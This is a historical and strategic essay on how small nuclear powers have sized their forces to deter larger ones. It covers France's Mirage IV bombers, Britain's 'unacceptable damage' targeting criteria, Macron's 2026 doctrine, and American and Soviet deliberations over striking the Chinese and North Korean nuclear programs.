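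France based the size of its bomber force on a plan for a joint attack. In April 1959 the French air force's chief of staff assumed that France, Britain and the United States would together destroy 20 Soviet cities about 2,500 kilometers away. France would need about 40 bombers to destroy its share of two cities. If it attacked alone, it would need at least 316 to overcome Soviet air defenses, but he dismissed that scenario as not credible. That figure appears to cover all 20 cities, so France's 36 bombers might still have destroyed some targets. But France had bought roughly enough planes for its share of an allied attack, and de Gaulle then presented them as an independent deterrent.

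The planes also had a shorter range than the plan required. The chief of staff had in mind the Mirage IVB, a long-range version that would have needed either larger engines from the United States or two extra engines. The armed forces minister canceled it in August 1959 because of the cost and the engineering risks, and chose the smaller Mirage IVA.

A 1961 air force map showed only one possible route to Moscow for France's Mirage IV bomber. It ran north over Denmark and Finland for about 1,650 miles and left no fuel for the return. Refueling in the air from American-built tankers added about 300 miles of range, so the bomber still had to fly 1,350 miles on its own fuel. It carried about 15,000 liters. If it flew half the way at supersonic speed, it burned roughly 17.5 liters per mile and could go about 860 miles. Even at its most economical speed, burning about 12 liters per mile, it would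 have run out after 1,250 miles, short of Moscow.

In 1961 the air staff evidently thought that Moscow was just within the plane's range, and the manufacturer, Dassault, told the prime minister that it was. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles soon put the city out of reach. To avoid them, crews planned from 1965 to attack at low altitude, where the plane burned so much more fuel that its range fell by half. It had no radar for following the terrain, which limited how low the crews could safely fly. The American columnist Joseph Alsop, who called the force "a military lemon of the first order", estimated that only one plane would deliver its bomb.

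These calculations are about Moscow, the most important target. Other cities on the 1959 list, such as Riga and Kaliningrad, were hundreds of miles closer, so France could threaten some damage even though it probably could not reach Moscow.

France's 36 bombers could not have caused damage on the scale de Gaulle described. Pelopidas and Philippe simulated a 50-kiloton bomb (50,000 tons of TNT) exploding a kilometer above the center of several Soviet cities, and adjusted the results to 1965 populations. They estimated between 40,000 and 130,000 deaths per city. If each bomber had reached a different city and killed 130,000 people, the total would have been under 5 million. De Gaulle's statements in 1962 and 1963 implied 30 to 60 million deaths.

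This undercuts Gallois's claim that a small chance of retaliation was enough. If the bombers could do only a tenth of the intended damage, the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises from the 5 percent in the earlier example to 50 percent. Damage is not simply proportional to deaths, but with such small bombs France needed a good chance of retaliating, and its bombers did not provide one.

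Normally only nine of the 36 French bombers, one at each airfield, were ready to take off at once, and getting them all into the air took about 18 hours. In 1972 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for the government, noted that France had no system to warn it of a missile attack. The committee saw a "high probability" that a Soviet first strike would destroy all 18 missile silos France had built by then, and rated the bombers' chances as "very poor" even if they had already moved to other airfields. It concluded that the force might be useful in a French first strike, but found it almost impossible to imagine France striking first.

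The chance of a successful disarming strike, s in the earlier formula, was close to 1 for France's land-based forces. The first French missile submarine began its patrols that same year, but a single submarine has to spend part of its time in port. Pelopidas and Philippe therefore argue that France had no credible retaliatory force until 1974 at the earliest, when a third submarine made it possible to keep one at sea at all times. They add that some documents suggest even this date is too early.

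Several French officials had foreseen the problem. Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the atomic energy commission, warned de Gaulle in July 1959 that a small arsenal could create "a dangerous illusion of force and independence". General André Puget, who headed the armed forces staff, wrote in 1961 that the Mirage force would have no deterrent value for France by itself. Some officials valued it mainly as a way to draw in the United States. A 1963 CIA report records a French source calling the bombers obsolete before they had entered service. The historian Claude Carlier identifies that source as Gallois, who was by then head of sales at Dassault. De Gaulle believed that Gallois had denied it.

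### From 2 megatons to 84

Tertrais asks a narrower question: whether France's weapons matched its intentions up to 1981. By his figures, the force grew quickly once France had submarines and thermonuclear warheads.

| Period | Bombers | Missiles in silos | Missiles on submarines | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | 36 × 60 kilotons | None | None | 2.2 megatons |
| 1974 | 36 × 60 kilotons | 18 × 150 kilotons | 32 × 500 kilotons | 20.9 megatons |
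| 1981 | 36 × 60 kilotons | 18 × 1 megaton | 64 × 1 megaton | 84.2 megatons |

Total yield overstates the growth in the force's destructive power, because a bomb with ten times the yield destroys only about five times the area. Planners allow for this by converting yields into megaton equivalents. By that measure, the force grew from about 6 megaton equivalents in the late 1960s to 31 in 1974 and 88 in 1981, a 16-fold increase rather than the 39-fold increase in total yield shown in the table. In the 1960s, McNamara's staff calculated that destroying 30 percent of the Soviet population and 75 percent of Soviet industry would take about 400 megaton equivalents.

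Poirier estimated that by 1970 France could kill 14 to 18 million Soviet citizens, with a 50 percent probability of success. Tertrais cites this to show how far France still was from its goals, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures. France's whole force that year was 36 bombs of about 60 kilotons, so each would have had to kill between 390,000 and 500,000 people, at least three times Pelopidas and Philippe's highest estimate. Poirier may have counted missiles that France was about to deploy, or used a broader definition of casualties. If he meant immediate deaths from the bombers alone, his estimate was probably much too high.

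To assess France's forces in 1981, Tertrais uses calculations that an American analyst published in 1974. The 50 largest Soviet cities had about 46 million inhabitants, and destroying them would take 85 one-megaton warheads. France had 82 such warheads in 1981, along with its bombers. Tertrais concludes that France could threaten roughly as many people as lived in France, and so met de Gaulle's standard of equivalence about 20 years after he had set it.

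This measure of equivalence is generous to France, because the 46 million includes everyone living in those cities, many of whom would have survived. It also required nearly every French warhead to survive and reach its target. If a Soviet attack had destroyed the silos, the airfields and two of the four submarines while they were in port, 32 of the large warheads would have remained. By the same American calculations, that was enough for the ten largest Soviet cities, which had 21 million inhabitants. That is less than half of what equivalence required, but the cities included Moscow and Leningrad, and the damage would surely have been more than tearing off an arm. By 1981 France had a serious second-strike force, whether or not it met its official goal.

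Tertrais agrees with Pelopidas and Philippe on most of the early history. He called the French bomb "a program without a strategy", a phrase they quote with approval. All three find that France chose its weapons first and worked out the doctrine later, and that for well over a decade the weapons could not do what the president said they could. They disagree about how much the bombers could have achieved. Tertrais assumes, for the sake of calculation, that about 30 would have dropped their bombs, while Pelopidas and Philippe doubt that more than a few would have got through.

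Tertrais leaves open whether the early force deterred anyone, but Pelopidas and Philippe argue that it had no deterrent value as an independent force, because French officials, allies and adversaries all knew its weaknesses. The low death toll alone does not prove this, since de Gaulle had set goals well above what proportional deterrence required. The evidence about survival supports their argument more strongly, because Gallois himself wrote that retaliatory forces had to be sure of surviving, and the French force did not meet that condition before 1972.

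### How Britain turned a phrase into a target list

Britain had to answer the same question about the same opponent. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) uses government files to reconstruct how British officials did so. John Ainslie worked for the Scottish Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, but he quotes the officials at length and bases most of his argument on their words.

In the late 1950s a military study group known as JIGSAW tried to work out how much damage would make a country break down. It thought this would happen if an attack affected half the population, or three-quarters of those living in cities. One of its estimates was that this would take 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads on the Soviet Union, and another was 17,670. A second committee set these numbers aside and picked 40 cities. Attacking them would take 44 warheads and kill 38 million people. The committee's chairman considered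 40 arbitrary and proposed 10. The air force thought 10 was too few, the Treasury wanted a low number to save money, and ministers settled on 15.

In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee ranked Soviet cities by population, economic importance and role in government. It judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow, but that losing only the five largest might be enough, because it would put the Soviet Union at "an unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". Gallois made the same argument about imbalance for France. Moscow was one of the five cities, so officials came to call the lower threshold the Moscow criterion.

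The thresholds suited the missile submarines that Britain was about to acquire. Each would carry 16 American Polaris missiles, and planners expected 13 to reach their targets. One submarine could therefore destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities, and two could destroy about 20.

After the Soviet Union built missile defenses around Moscow, British defense chiefs redefined the criterion in 1972. They reasoned that Soviet leaders had revealed what they valued most by choosing what to defend, so a force that could get through those defenses would by definition be able to do unacceptable damage. This let engineers assess the force by studying missiles and radars, without having to settle what Soviet leaders valued, which nobody in London could do. But it also meant that Britain had to spend more whenever the Soviet Union improved Moscow's defenses, even if the loss of other cities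 would have been enough to deter Soviet leaders.

Hermann Bondi, the British defense ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested in 1971 that if Britain wanted only to protect itself, the loss of Riga or Odessa might be "quite sufficient" to deter Moscow. Two colleagues objected. One asked whether he would want to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force to have a 50 percent chance of destroying Riga, and Bondi revised his paper. The objection had more to do with Britain's standing than with what would deter Moscow.

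Britain could not always meet its own standard. From 1976 it could no longer be sure that missiles from a single Polaris submarine would get through Moscow's defenses. An upgrade called Chevaline, which used decoys to swamp those defenses, was not ready until 1982. In the meantime, when only one submarine was at sea, the plan was to attack five or ten cities without missile defenses.

In October 1977 two senior ministers, David Owen and Denis Healey, questioned whether Britain needed to be able to destroy Moscow. The prime minister, James Callaghan, agreed to a study. Officials broadened it to cover what the successor to Polaris should be able to do, and Sir Antony Duff of the Foreign Office led it. Ron Mason, chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, led a companion study of the possible weapons. The two studies formed the Duff-Mason report of 1978.

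Duff's group considered two definitions of unacceptable damage. The first was damage that outweighed what the Soviet Union would gain by eliminating Britain or seizing its resources. This is almost exactly how the French defined proportional deterrence. The second was damage that would leave the Soviet Union unable to compete with the United States and China for a considerable time. From these definitions the group drew up a short list of target options. The last column shows how many submarines armed with Trident, the American missile that Britain eventually chose, would have to be at sea.

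| Option | Targets | Submarines at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Command centers in and around Moscow, including underground bunkers | 2 |
| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities | 1 |
| 3a | Ten cities, not including Moscow | 1 |
| 3b | 30 targets outside Moscow, with one warhead on each | 1 |

A city counted as destroyed if an attack severely damaged 40 percent of its buildings, down from the 50 percent planners had used earlier. They expected an attack at the lower level to kill at least 40 percent of the city's people outright and leave another 15 percent needing hospital treatment. The group worked out this part of the standard in detail, but Ainslie found no explanation of why the number of cities should be four or ten. He thinks the group probably took these numbers from earlier plans.

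Duff's group thought option 1 would deter most reliably and option 3 least, but that any of them would be adequate. That was awkward for the defense ministry, because the case for Chevaline rested on the need to hit Moscow, and the ten-city option left Moscow out. Officials persuaded Callaghan to keep the report from Owen and Healey for six months, during which he approved another year of funding for Chevaline.

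Owen argued in his own paper that threatening one million deaths anywhere in the Soviet Union would be more than enough to deter Soviet leaders. He doubted that they would risk "even a single major Soviet city" for the limited gain of attacking Britain alone. Michael Quinlan, the defense ministry's leading thinker on nuclear policy, replied that the report's options were about ten times as destructive as Owen's proposal. Quinlan argued that the threatened damage should bear some relation to the 20 million Soviet civilians who had died in the Second World War.

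Owen's reasoning seems better. The Soviet Union suffered those losses while resisting an invasion that threatened its existence, whereas attacking Britain would have been a choice. Quinlan's better point, though he did not put it this way, was that if Soviet leaders doubted that Britain would retaliate, a small chance of a million deaths might not have been enough to deter them.

When ministers discussed the report in December 1978, they found all the options "unnecessarily exacting" and thought that threatening fewer than ten cities, excluding Moscow, might be enough. A year later Margaret Thatcher's government chose Trident, apparently without deciding which of the options Trident had to satisfy. The navy had concluded in 1977, before the study of criteria began, that Trident was the best choice. Quinlan later admitted that in the early years officials had mostly worked out what the existing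 or planned force could do and then asked whether that was enough. Ainslie thinks this description fits the later decades equally well. It also fits France.

The UK government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) defines "unacceptable loss" as damage that an aggressor would judge to outweigh any benefit from its action, but does not quantify it.

### The French standard in 2026

French presidents used the phrase "unacceptable damage" in a similar sense for decades. Macron left it out of his nuclear policy speech on March 2, 2026, at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines. Instead, he said that if France used its arsenal, no state, "however vast, could recover". Héloïse Fayet pointed out the change in *France has a new nuclear doctrine of ‘forward deterrence’ for Europe*, an analysis for the French research institute Ifri, and called the new wording more evasive.

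According to Albessard (2026), in *"Forward Deterrence" and the New Age of France's Nuclear Deterrence*, the old phrase implied a comparison with what the adversary stood to gain, while the new one suggests something closer to irreversible devastation. De Gaulle had made a similar change when he went from threatening to tear off an arm to threatening a mortal wound. But the policy may not have changed. In *Time for Strategic Clarity*, published after the speech, the French Ministry of the Armed Forces still describes the arsenal as sized to inflict "unacceptable damage" and insists that the principle is the same.

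In the same speech, Macron ordered an increase in warheads, ending more than three decades of reductions. France had more than 540 warheads in 1992 and has about 290 now, as Astrid Chevreuil notes in *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis for the American research institute CSIS. For most of the past two decades, French presidents had kept to a ceiling of 300. Macron did not announce a new ceiling and said France would stop publishing the size of its stockpile.

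The main military reason for the increase is that Russia is getting better at air and missile defense and at hunting submarines. Even a country that wants only to do a fixed amount of damage needs more weapons if fewer will get through. To land 100 warheads, it needs 125 if it expects 80 percent to arrive, and 200 if it expects only half to. Chevreuil therefore thinks that France has redefined sufficiency without abandoning it, and adds that the larger arsenal was also meant to reassure the European allies to whom Macron offered closer cooperation. Albessard sees a departure from the principle. Outsiders will find it hard to tell who is right without a published total or a stated level of damage.

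The secrecy may make an adversary more cautious, since the adversary will have to plan for a larger force than France may have. But Fayet warns that France will lose some of its standing to ask other nuclear states for openness.

France today has far more destructive power than its first bombers carried. Macron said that a single submarine carries close to a thousand times the power of the first nuclear bombs. By the same measure, all 36 bombs of the late 1960s together had about 150 times the power.

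### Soviet views and the absence of an attack

Whether the early French force deterred the Soviet Union depends on what Soviet leaders believed, and the evidence about that is thin. In March 1964 the Soviet embassy in Paris reported a view, common in the United States and among many French politicians, that French weapons would add little to Western nuclear strength for some years. Another Soviet assessment, from 1965, described them as leverage for France against its own allies. Pelopidas and Philippe found no sign that the Mirage IV had influenced the design of Soviet air defenses. They also recount that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, reportedly told President Georges Pompidou "You have just destroyed France" after inviting him to turn a launch key during a visit to a Soviet missile command in October 1970.

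This suggests, but falls well short of proving, that Soviet officials did not take the force very seriously. The embassy was passing on other people's opinions. Brezhnev's joke was about what the Soviet Union could do to France, which nobody doubted, and does not show what he thought France could do in return.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Soviet leaders took small nuclear forces seriously enough to build an expensive defense against them. In 1977 Quinlan argued that the missile defenses around Moscow must have been meant to stop British, French or Chinese missiles, because the United States could easily have swamped them. But he was inferring Soviet motives from the design of the system, and he was defending the cost of Chevaline at the time.

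The Soviet Union never attacked France, but this does not show that French nuclear weapons deterred it. It had not attacked France before France acquired a nuclear force in 1964. It also did not attack West Germany or Italy, which had American protection but no bombs of their own, or Sweden and Austria, which had neither. Soviet leaders may never have wanted to invade Western Europe, or the American arsenal may have been enough to stop them.

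Peace is also weak evidence that the French bomb deterred an attack, because war was unlikely in any case. If the bomb had cut the chance of a Soviet attack in the 1960s from 2 percent to 1 percent, the doctrine would have been a great success. But the chance of peace would have been 99 percent with the bomb and 98 percent without it, so the lack of an attack tells us little about whether the bomb worked.

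McNamara warned that a weak nuclear force would invite a preemptive strike, and none came during the eight years when the French force was most exposed. Nothing visible happened between 1976 and 1982 either, when Britain could not be sure that missiles from a single submarine would reach Moscow. But no crisis in those years brought the Soviet Union close to war with either country, so the strengths and weaknesses of the two forces were not really tested, which limits what critics can claim.

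Better evidence would be a record of Soviet leaders considering an attack on Western Europe and deciding against it because of what France might do. In 2004 Tertrais wrote that nobody had yet done the thorough research on Soviet perceptions needed to judge the strategy's credibility. Pelopidas and Philippe, who wrote later and had access to some Soviet documents, cite no record of such a decision.

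## China and North Korea: when the stronger side considered striking first

The cases of China and North Korea provide better evidence of what the stronger side was thinking. American officials studied how to destroy China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964, and North Korea's in 1994 and 2017. In 1969 the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites. None of these attacks took place. But in 1963 China had no bomb, and in 1994 North Korea had at most one or two, so fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain much of the restraint in those years.

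### American plans against the Chinese program

Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan. He thought even a few weapons would raise China's standing, though he did not expect to match the American arsenal. According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to trace what his administration considered doing about China's nuclear program.

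In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. They included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Taiwan's Nationalist government, conventional air attacks on nuclear sites, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called the use of overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign the ban and then break it, that it might retaliate, that the fighting might escalate, and that the United States would have trouble justifying the attack to the rest of the world. LeMay was one of the most aggressive American commanders of the period, so his doubts carry some weight.

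The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. China was still formally a Soviet ally, though the two governments were quarreling openly. Kennedy was even willing to give up a planned NATO nuclear force that Moscow disliked. But the Soviet ambassador refused to discuss China in May, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed no interest in July. He told Kennedy's envoy that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because those who lacked such weapons shouted the loudest.

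The administration then considered acting without Moscow. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the chiefs to plan a conventional attack that would delay the Chinese program as much as possible. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids with American transport. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, an industrial city in northern China, without China shooting them down. He did not want to repeat the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

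The raid might also have hit the wrong target. American analysts thought that Baotou produced plutonium and that China's first bomb would use plutonium. The plant actually processed uranium, and the bomb used highly enriched uranium, which China was preparing to make at Lanzhou. A successful raid on Baotou could have set the program back but probably would not have ended it, and the United States would then have faced an angrier China that was still building a bomb.

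Officials also began to see less reason to stop China from getting the bomb. In late 1963 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. Even if China built intercontinental missiles, the United States would remain far ahead, and China would probably keep fighting border wars and supporting revolutionaries as before. Johnson recommended no change in American policy.

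The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits this analysis with preventing a nuclear war. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remained attracted to the use of force. Other factors also weighed against an attack. By the late summer of 1964, President Lyndon Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and Moscow was still unresponsive. China tested its bomb on October 16. American officials kept discussing an attack for some months, but the most senior of them thought it viable only if China first committed major aggression.

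China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons before that date, but its army had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea ten years earlier, and it had a large territory in which to hide things. The United States seems to have held back because it feared a wider war, had no Soviet partner, had poor intelligence and came to see the danger as smaller. A State Department study of October 1963, which the National Security Archive has described, found that the bomb would have "direct military value" to China in deterring attacks on its territory.

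### The border war of 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had become its most dangerous enemy. On the morning of March 2, 20 to 30 Chinese border guards marched across the ice to Zhenbao, a small uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. About 300 Chinese soldiers had hidden there overnight. When Soviet guards came to order the marchers off, as they usually did, the Chinese opened fire, and the two sides fought for nearly two hours.

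*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) argues that Mao meant the ambush to deter the Soviet Union. The Soviets had been building up forces along the border, and after invading Czechoslovakia in 1968 they had claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries. Mao wanted to show that China would fight back, but Soviet leaders saw only aggression. They sent more troops to the border, and on March 15 the two armies fought again on the island with larger forces. Gerson finds that China's nuclear weapons had little influence on the decision to attack and made Mao neither bolder nor more careful.

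Moscow now combined offers of talks with hints that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. China dismissed the hints in the spring. On August 27, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Chinese leaders found these private inquiries much more convincing than public threats and agreed to talks a few weeks later.

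Chinese leaders then began to fear that the talks were cover for a Soviet surprise attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on October 18 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. Soviet leaders had wanted China to take their threats seriously, but Gerson thinks the reaction went well beyond what they intended. The alert was also dangerous because China's government was frightened and its nuclear force was primitive. It could have led to an accidental launch or convinced Moscow that China was about to attack.

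Later estimates put China's 1969 stockpile at about 50 warheads, but China could not have delivered all of them. It had some Soviet-designed bombers and a few DF-2 missiles, which had a range of roughly 1,250 kilometers and took a long time to prepare for launch. These could have reached Vladivostok and other cities in the Soviet east, but Moscow was far out of range. Soviet planners could reasonably hope to destroy most of the force on the ground, but could not be sure of destroying all of it.

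Chinese leaders did not rely on it either. According to Gerson, their main deterrent was manpower and the prospect of a long conventional war. NATO had planned to use nuclear weapons against a larger conventional army, whereas China used its army to deter a nuclear attack. The National Interest's *In 1969, Russia and China Nearly Went to Nuclear War* notes that China had the largest army in the world, much of it within reach of the border, while the Soviet Union kept most of its strength in Europe.

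Soviet leaders' views of this are less certain. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote in his memoirs that colleagues had told him the defense minister, Andrei Grechko, favored a massive nuclear attack to get rid of the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, another senior officer, reportedly objected that a few bombs could not destroy so large a country, and that the Soviet Union would face an endless war against a huge population trained in guerrilla fighting. If this secondhand account is right, at least some Soviet officers were more impressed by China's army and size than by its missiles.

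Soviet leaders also had to consider how the United States would react. In a conversation published by the National Security Archive, an American official, John Holdridge, told a Soviet diplomat that a full-scale war might spread to other parts of the world. In August another Soviet diplomat asked directly what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites, and in September the Nixon administration said publicly that a larger war would deeply concern it. The French had hoped for a similar effect, arguing that the Soviet Union would not risk weakening itself in front of its main rival.

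China's ambush was meant to deter the Soviet Union but instead provoked the most serious threat China had faced since the Korean War. Soviet threats brought China into negotiations, and Gerson considers this a rare success for nuclear compellence, the use of nuclear threats to make an opponent act rather than refrain from acting. But Moscow had not asked for much. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino-Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), the talks that opened in October 1969 produced no final settlement for more than a decade.

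Whether China deterred a Soviet strike depends on whether Moscow ever intended one. If the threats were only meant to produce talks, they succeeded, and China had no strike to deter. If Grechko's proposal was serious, the prospect of a long war probably did more to stop it than China's small arsenal did. Either way, China's roughly 50 warheads did not prevent nuclear threats against it or keep its leaders from fleeing the capital.

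### Relying on the attacker's doubts

China could not make its nuclear force secure in the 1970s, and for a long time afterward it did not try very hard. Fravel and Medeiros (2010) find in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* that China remained vulnerable to a first strike for more than three decades after its first test. A lack of money and technology only partly explains this, because both became easier to obtain after the early 1980s. Senior leaders also believed that deterrence required few weapons, and internal politics made it hard to develop new doctrine. Assured retaliation, as Fravel and Medeiros use the term, means threatening a credible second strike with as few weapons as possible.

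For much of that time, Chinese retaliation was not assured. China relied instead on what Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls "first strike uncertainty". An attacker might expect to destroy most Chinese weapons but could not be confident of destroying all of them.

If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon, independent of the others, it has a 35 percent chance of destroying all of a force of ten and a 12 percent chance of destroying all of a force of twenty. On average it would destroy 18 of the 20, an excellent result in most military operations, but it would still probably lose a city. A small state can therefore gain a lot of protection by adding a few well-hidden weapons.

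The independence matters, though. If the twenty weapons are at three bases, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying everything at each, its chance of destroying them all rises to 73 percent. The chance also rises if the attacker learns how the weaker side disguises its launchers, because it may then find all of them at once. A state that relies on the attacker's uncertainty has to hide its weapons in different ways and places, and it can't tell how well it has succeeded.

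Wu treats 1969 as evidence that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter an attack. Some Chinese weapons might have survived a Soviet attack that year, but Moscow still threatened one. In Wu's account, the United States and the Soviet Union began to believe in Chinese retaliation only after China deployed the longer-range DF-3 missile in the mid-1970s. Wu adds that China's own leaders were not confident until about ten years later, when their missile forces could launch independently.

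In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled a Soviet attack on China's nuclear force in 1984 and U.S. attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was far from assured. Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

A low standard may have been enough because nobody had much reason to attack. The United States began working with China against the Soviet Union in the early 1970s, and China's relations with Moscow improved in the 1980s. As with the French bomb in the 1960s, the absence of an attack doesn't show that the same force would have been enough in a war over something larger, such as Taiwan.

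Chinese leaders seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads by mid-2024, and expected many more by 2030. Abraham Denmark and Caitlin Talmadge, whose argument *Threading the Needle* discusses, write that Chinese strategists have had to worry that the United States might make nuclear threats in an extreme crisis. A larger Chinese force makes such threats harder to believe, and may also make China more willing to use conventional forces against Taiwan.

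### The plan to strike Yongbyon in 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began removing spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. The American defense secretary, William Perry, had the military prepare a plan to destroy the site with cruise missiles and other precise conventional weapons. He was confident that the strike would work without spreading radioactive material. American intelligence agencies thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and that plutonium could have been anywhere.

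Perry was much more worried about what North Korea would do next. Military leaders gave President Clinton a casualty estimate that month, according to Don Oberdorfer, an American journalist who wrote a history of the two Koreas. They expected a war to cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days, in addition to a very large number of civilian casualties. General Gary Luck, who commanded American forces in Korea, thought a war might kill a million people and do a trillion dollars in economic damage.

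These figures are for a full-scale war, including a North Korean invasion of the South, not for artillery fire on Seoul alone. They apply to a strike on one site only if it led to such a war. North Korea might have chosen a smaller response, because a full-scale war would have ended in its defeat and the fall of its government. But the American commanders could not count on that, and the possible loss was large enough to deter them even if they were not certain that war would follow.

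In June Clinton was considering reinforcements for South Korea when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had offered to freeze the nuclear program, and the United States and North Korea signed an agreement in October. Nobody knows whether Clinton would have ordered the strike if Kim had refused. The fear of war made a strike a last resort, which gave Carter's visit time to succeed. North Korea gained that time through its conventional forces, since it had at most one or two bombs and no tested way to deliver them.

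### How much damage the artillery could do

North Korea's threat to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire" has strongly influenced American and South Korean policy. In the 1990s, North Korea began giving priority to artillery and rockets that could reach the city, according to the Modern War Institute's *Why North Korea's Artillery Threat Should Not Be Exaggerated*. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

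*North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett, 2020), a study for RAND, counted nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centers. It analyzed five different hypothetical attacks using the number of weapons, the population density of each target area, and assumptions about how many people would be outdoors, indoors or underground when the shells landed.

Casualty estimates vary widely. International Business Times reported 205,600 people killed or wounded in one hour of firing by all the artillery, and 130,000 in an hour of fire on Seoul. Most of the nearly 6,000 systems can't reach central Seoul, so the larger figure makes sense only for attacks on towns and cities all along the border. The Modern War Institute gives a range of about 4,500 to more than 200,000, depending on the length and scale of the attack. The low end is closer to a brief attack on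 a single target, such as the large display factory LG runs nine kilometers from the border.

The totals depend heavily on assumptions about shelter. People caught in the open during the first minutes are in much more danger than people in basements or subway stations, which Seoul has many of. The Nautilus Institute's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality* adds that about a quarter of North Korean shells may fail to explode, and that return fire has historically destroyed about 1 percent of an enemy's artillery per hour.

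At a loss rate of 1 percent an hour, 99 percent of the guns would remain after an hour, 79 percent after a day and almost half after three days. Return fire would therefore matter a great deal in a long war but do little against an hour-long barrage. RAND's researchers also thought it would be hard to do much damage to guns that North Korea keeps underground, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Missiles aren't the only threat from North Korea*.

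In *Lost Seoul* (2025), Anderson and Press model an artillery exchange under various conditions. According to a summary by the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, they find that losses in Seoul would be 10 to 100 times lower than the usual public estimates because South Korea has modernized its forces and prepared its civilians. If the usual estimate is 130,000, this implies losses of between 1,300 and 13,000.

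A wrong estimate can still deter as long as the stronger side believes it. In August 2017 Steve Bannon, President Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution unless someone could show him that ten million people in Seoul would not die in the first half hour "from conventional weapons". That is almost eighty times RAND's casualty figure for a whole hour. North Korea benefited from this exaggeration without doing anything, but it could lose that benefit if American officials accept the newer estimates.

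### What nuclear weapons added

In July 2017 North Korea tested two missiles that appeared able to reach parts of the United States, and in September it tested what was probably a hydrogen bomb. Trump threatened "fire and fury". American newspapers reported that officials were considering a limited attack, which became known as a "bloody nose" strike. It was meant to hurt North Korea enough to make it stop testing, without starting a war.

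Victor Cha, a former White House official who was in line to become ambassador to South Korea, opposed the idea and lost the appointment. In a January 2018 newspaper article, he pointed out that supporters of the strike contradicted themselves. They said the United States could not rely on deterring Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader since 2011, but their plan depended on deterring him from retaliating after American missiles had hit his country. Trump met Kim in Singapore that June, and talk of a strike faded.

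North Korea was stronger in 2017 than in 1994, but the United States held back from striking both times, so nuclear weapons can't fully explain its restraint. Artillery and nuclear weapons also deter different things. A threat to shell a border town in reply to a limited strike is believable, because the United States might well not respond by destroying the North Korean government. It almost certainly would if North Korea used a nuclear weapon, so a threat to use one over a small provocation is much harder to believe.

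Suppose a strike on North Korea's nuclear sites is worth 10 to the United States. If artillery would do 30 in damage and there is a 50 percent chance that North Korea would use it, the expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter the strike without any nuclear weapons. A nuclear reply that would do 200 in damage but has only a 4 percent chance of happening adds 8 to the expected loss. If Anderson and Press are right and artillery would do only 3 in damage, the expected loss from shelling falls to 1.5. The total is then 9.5, slightly too little to deter the strike.

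If American and South Korean troops invaded and marched on Pyongyang, Kim would have little left to lose and would be much more likely to use nuclear weapons. *Countering the Risks of North Korean Nuclear Weapons* (Bennett, Choi and colleagues, 2021) estimates that even a few weapons could kill or seriously injure millions of people in South Korean or American cities. Artillery can't do damage on that scale, and it would probably weaken as the war went on.

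Long-range missiles also changed who would suffer in a war. In 1994, a war would have harmed South Koreans, Americans stationed there, and perhaps Japan. North Korea was deterring the United States by threatening an ally, which works only to the extent that the United States cares about the ally's safety. In August 2017, Senator Lindsey Graham said Trump had told him that if thousands of people died in a war, they would die over there, not in America. That argument no longer holds once a North Korean missile can reach Los Angeles.

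The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. Kim has called for rapid growth in the arsenal, so the number has probably risen since. North Korea has also tested solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which need much less preparation before launch than the older liquid-fuel ones and so leave an attacker less time to find and destroy them.

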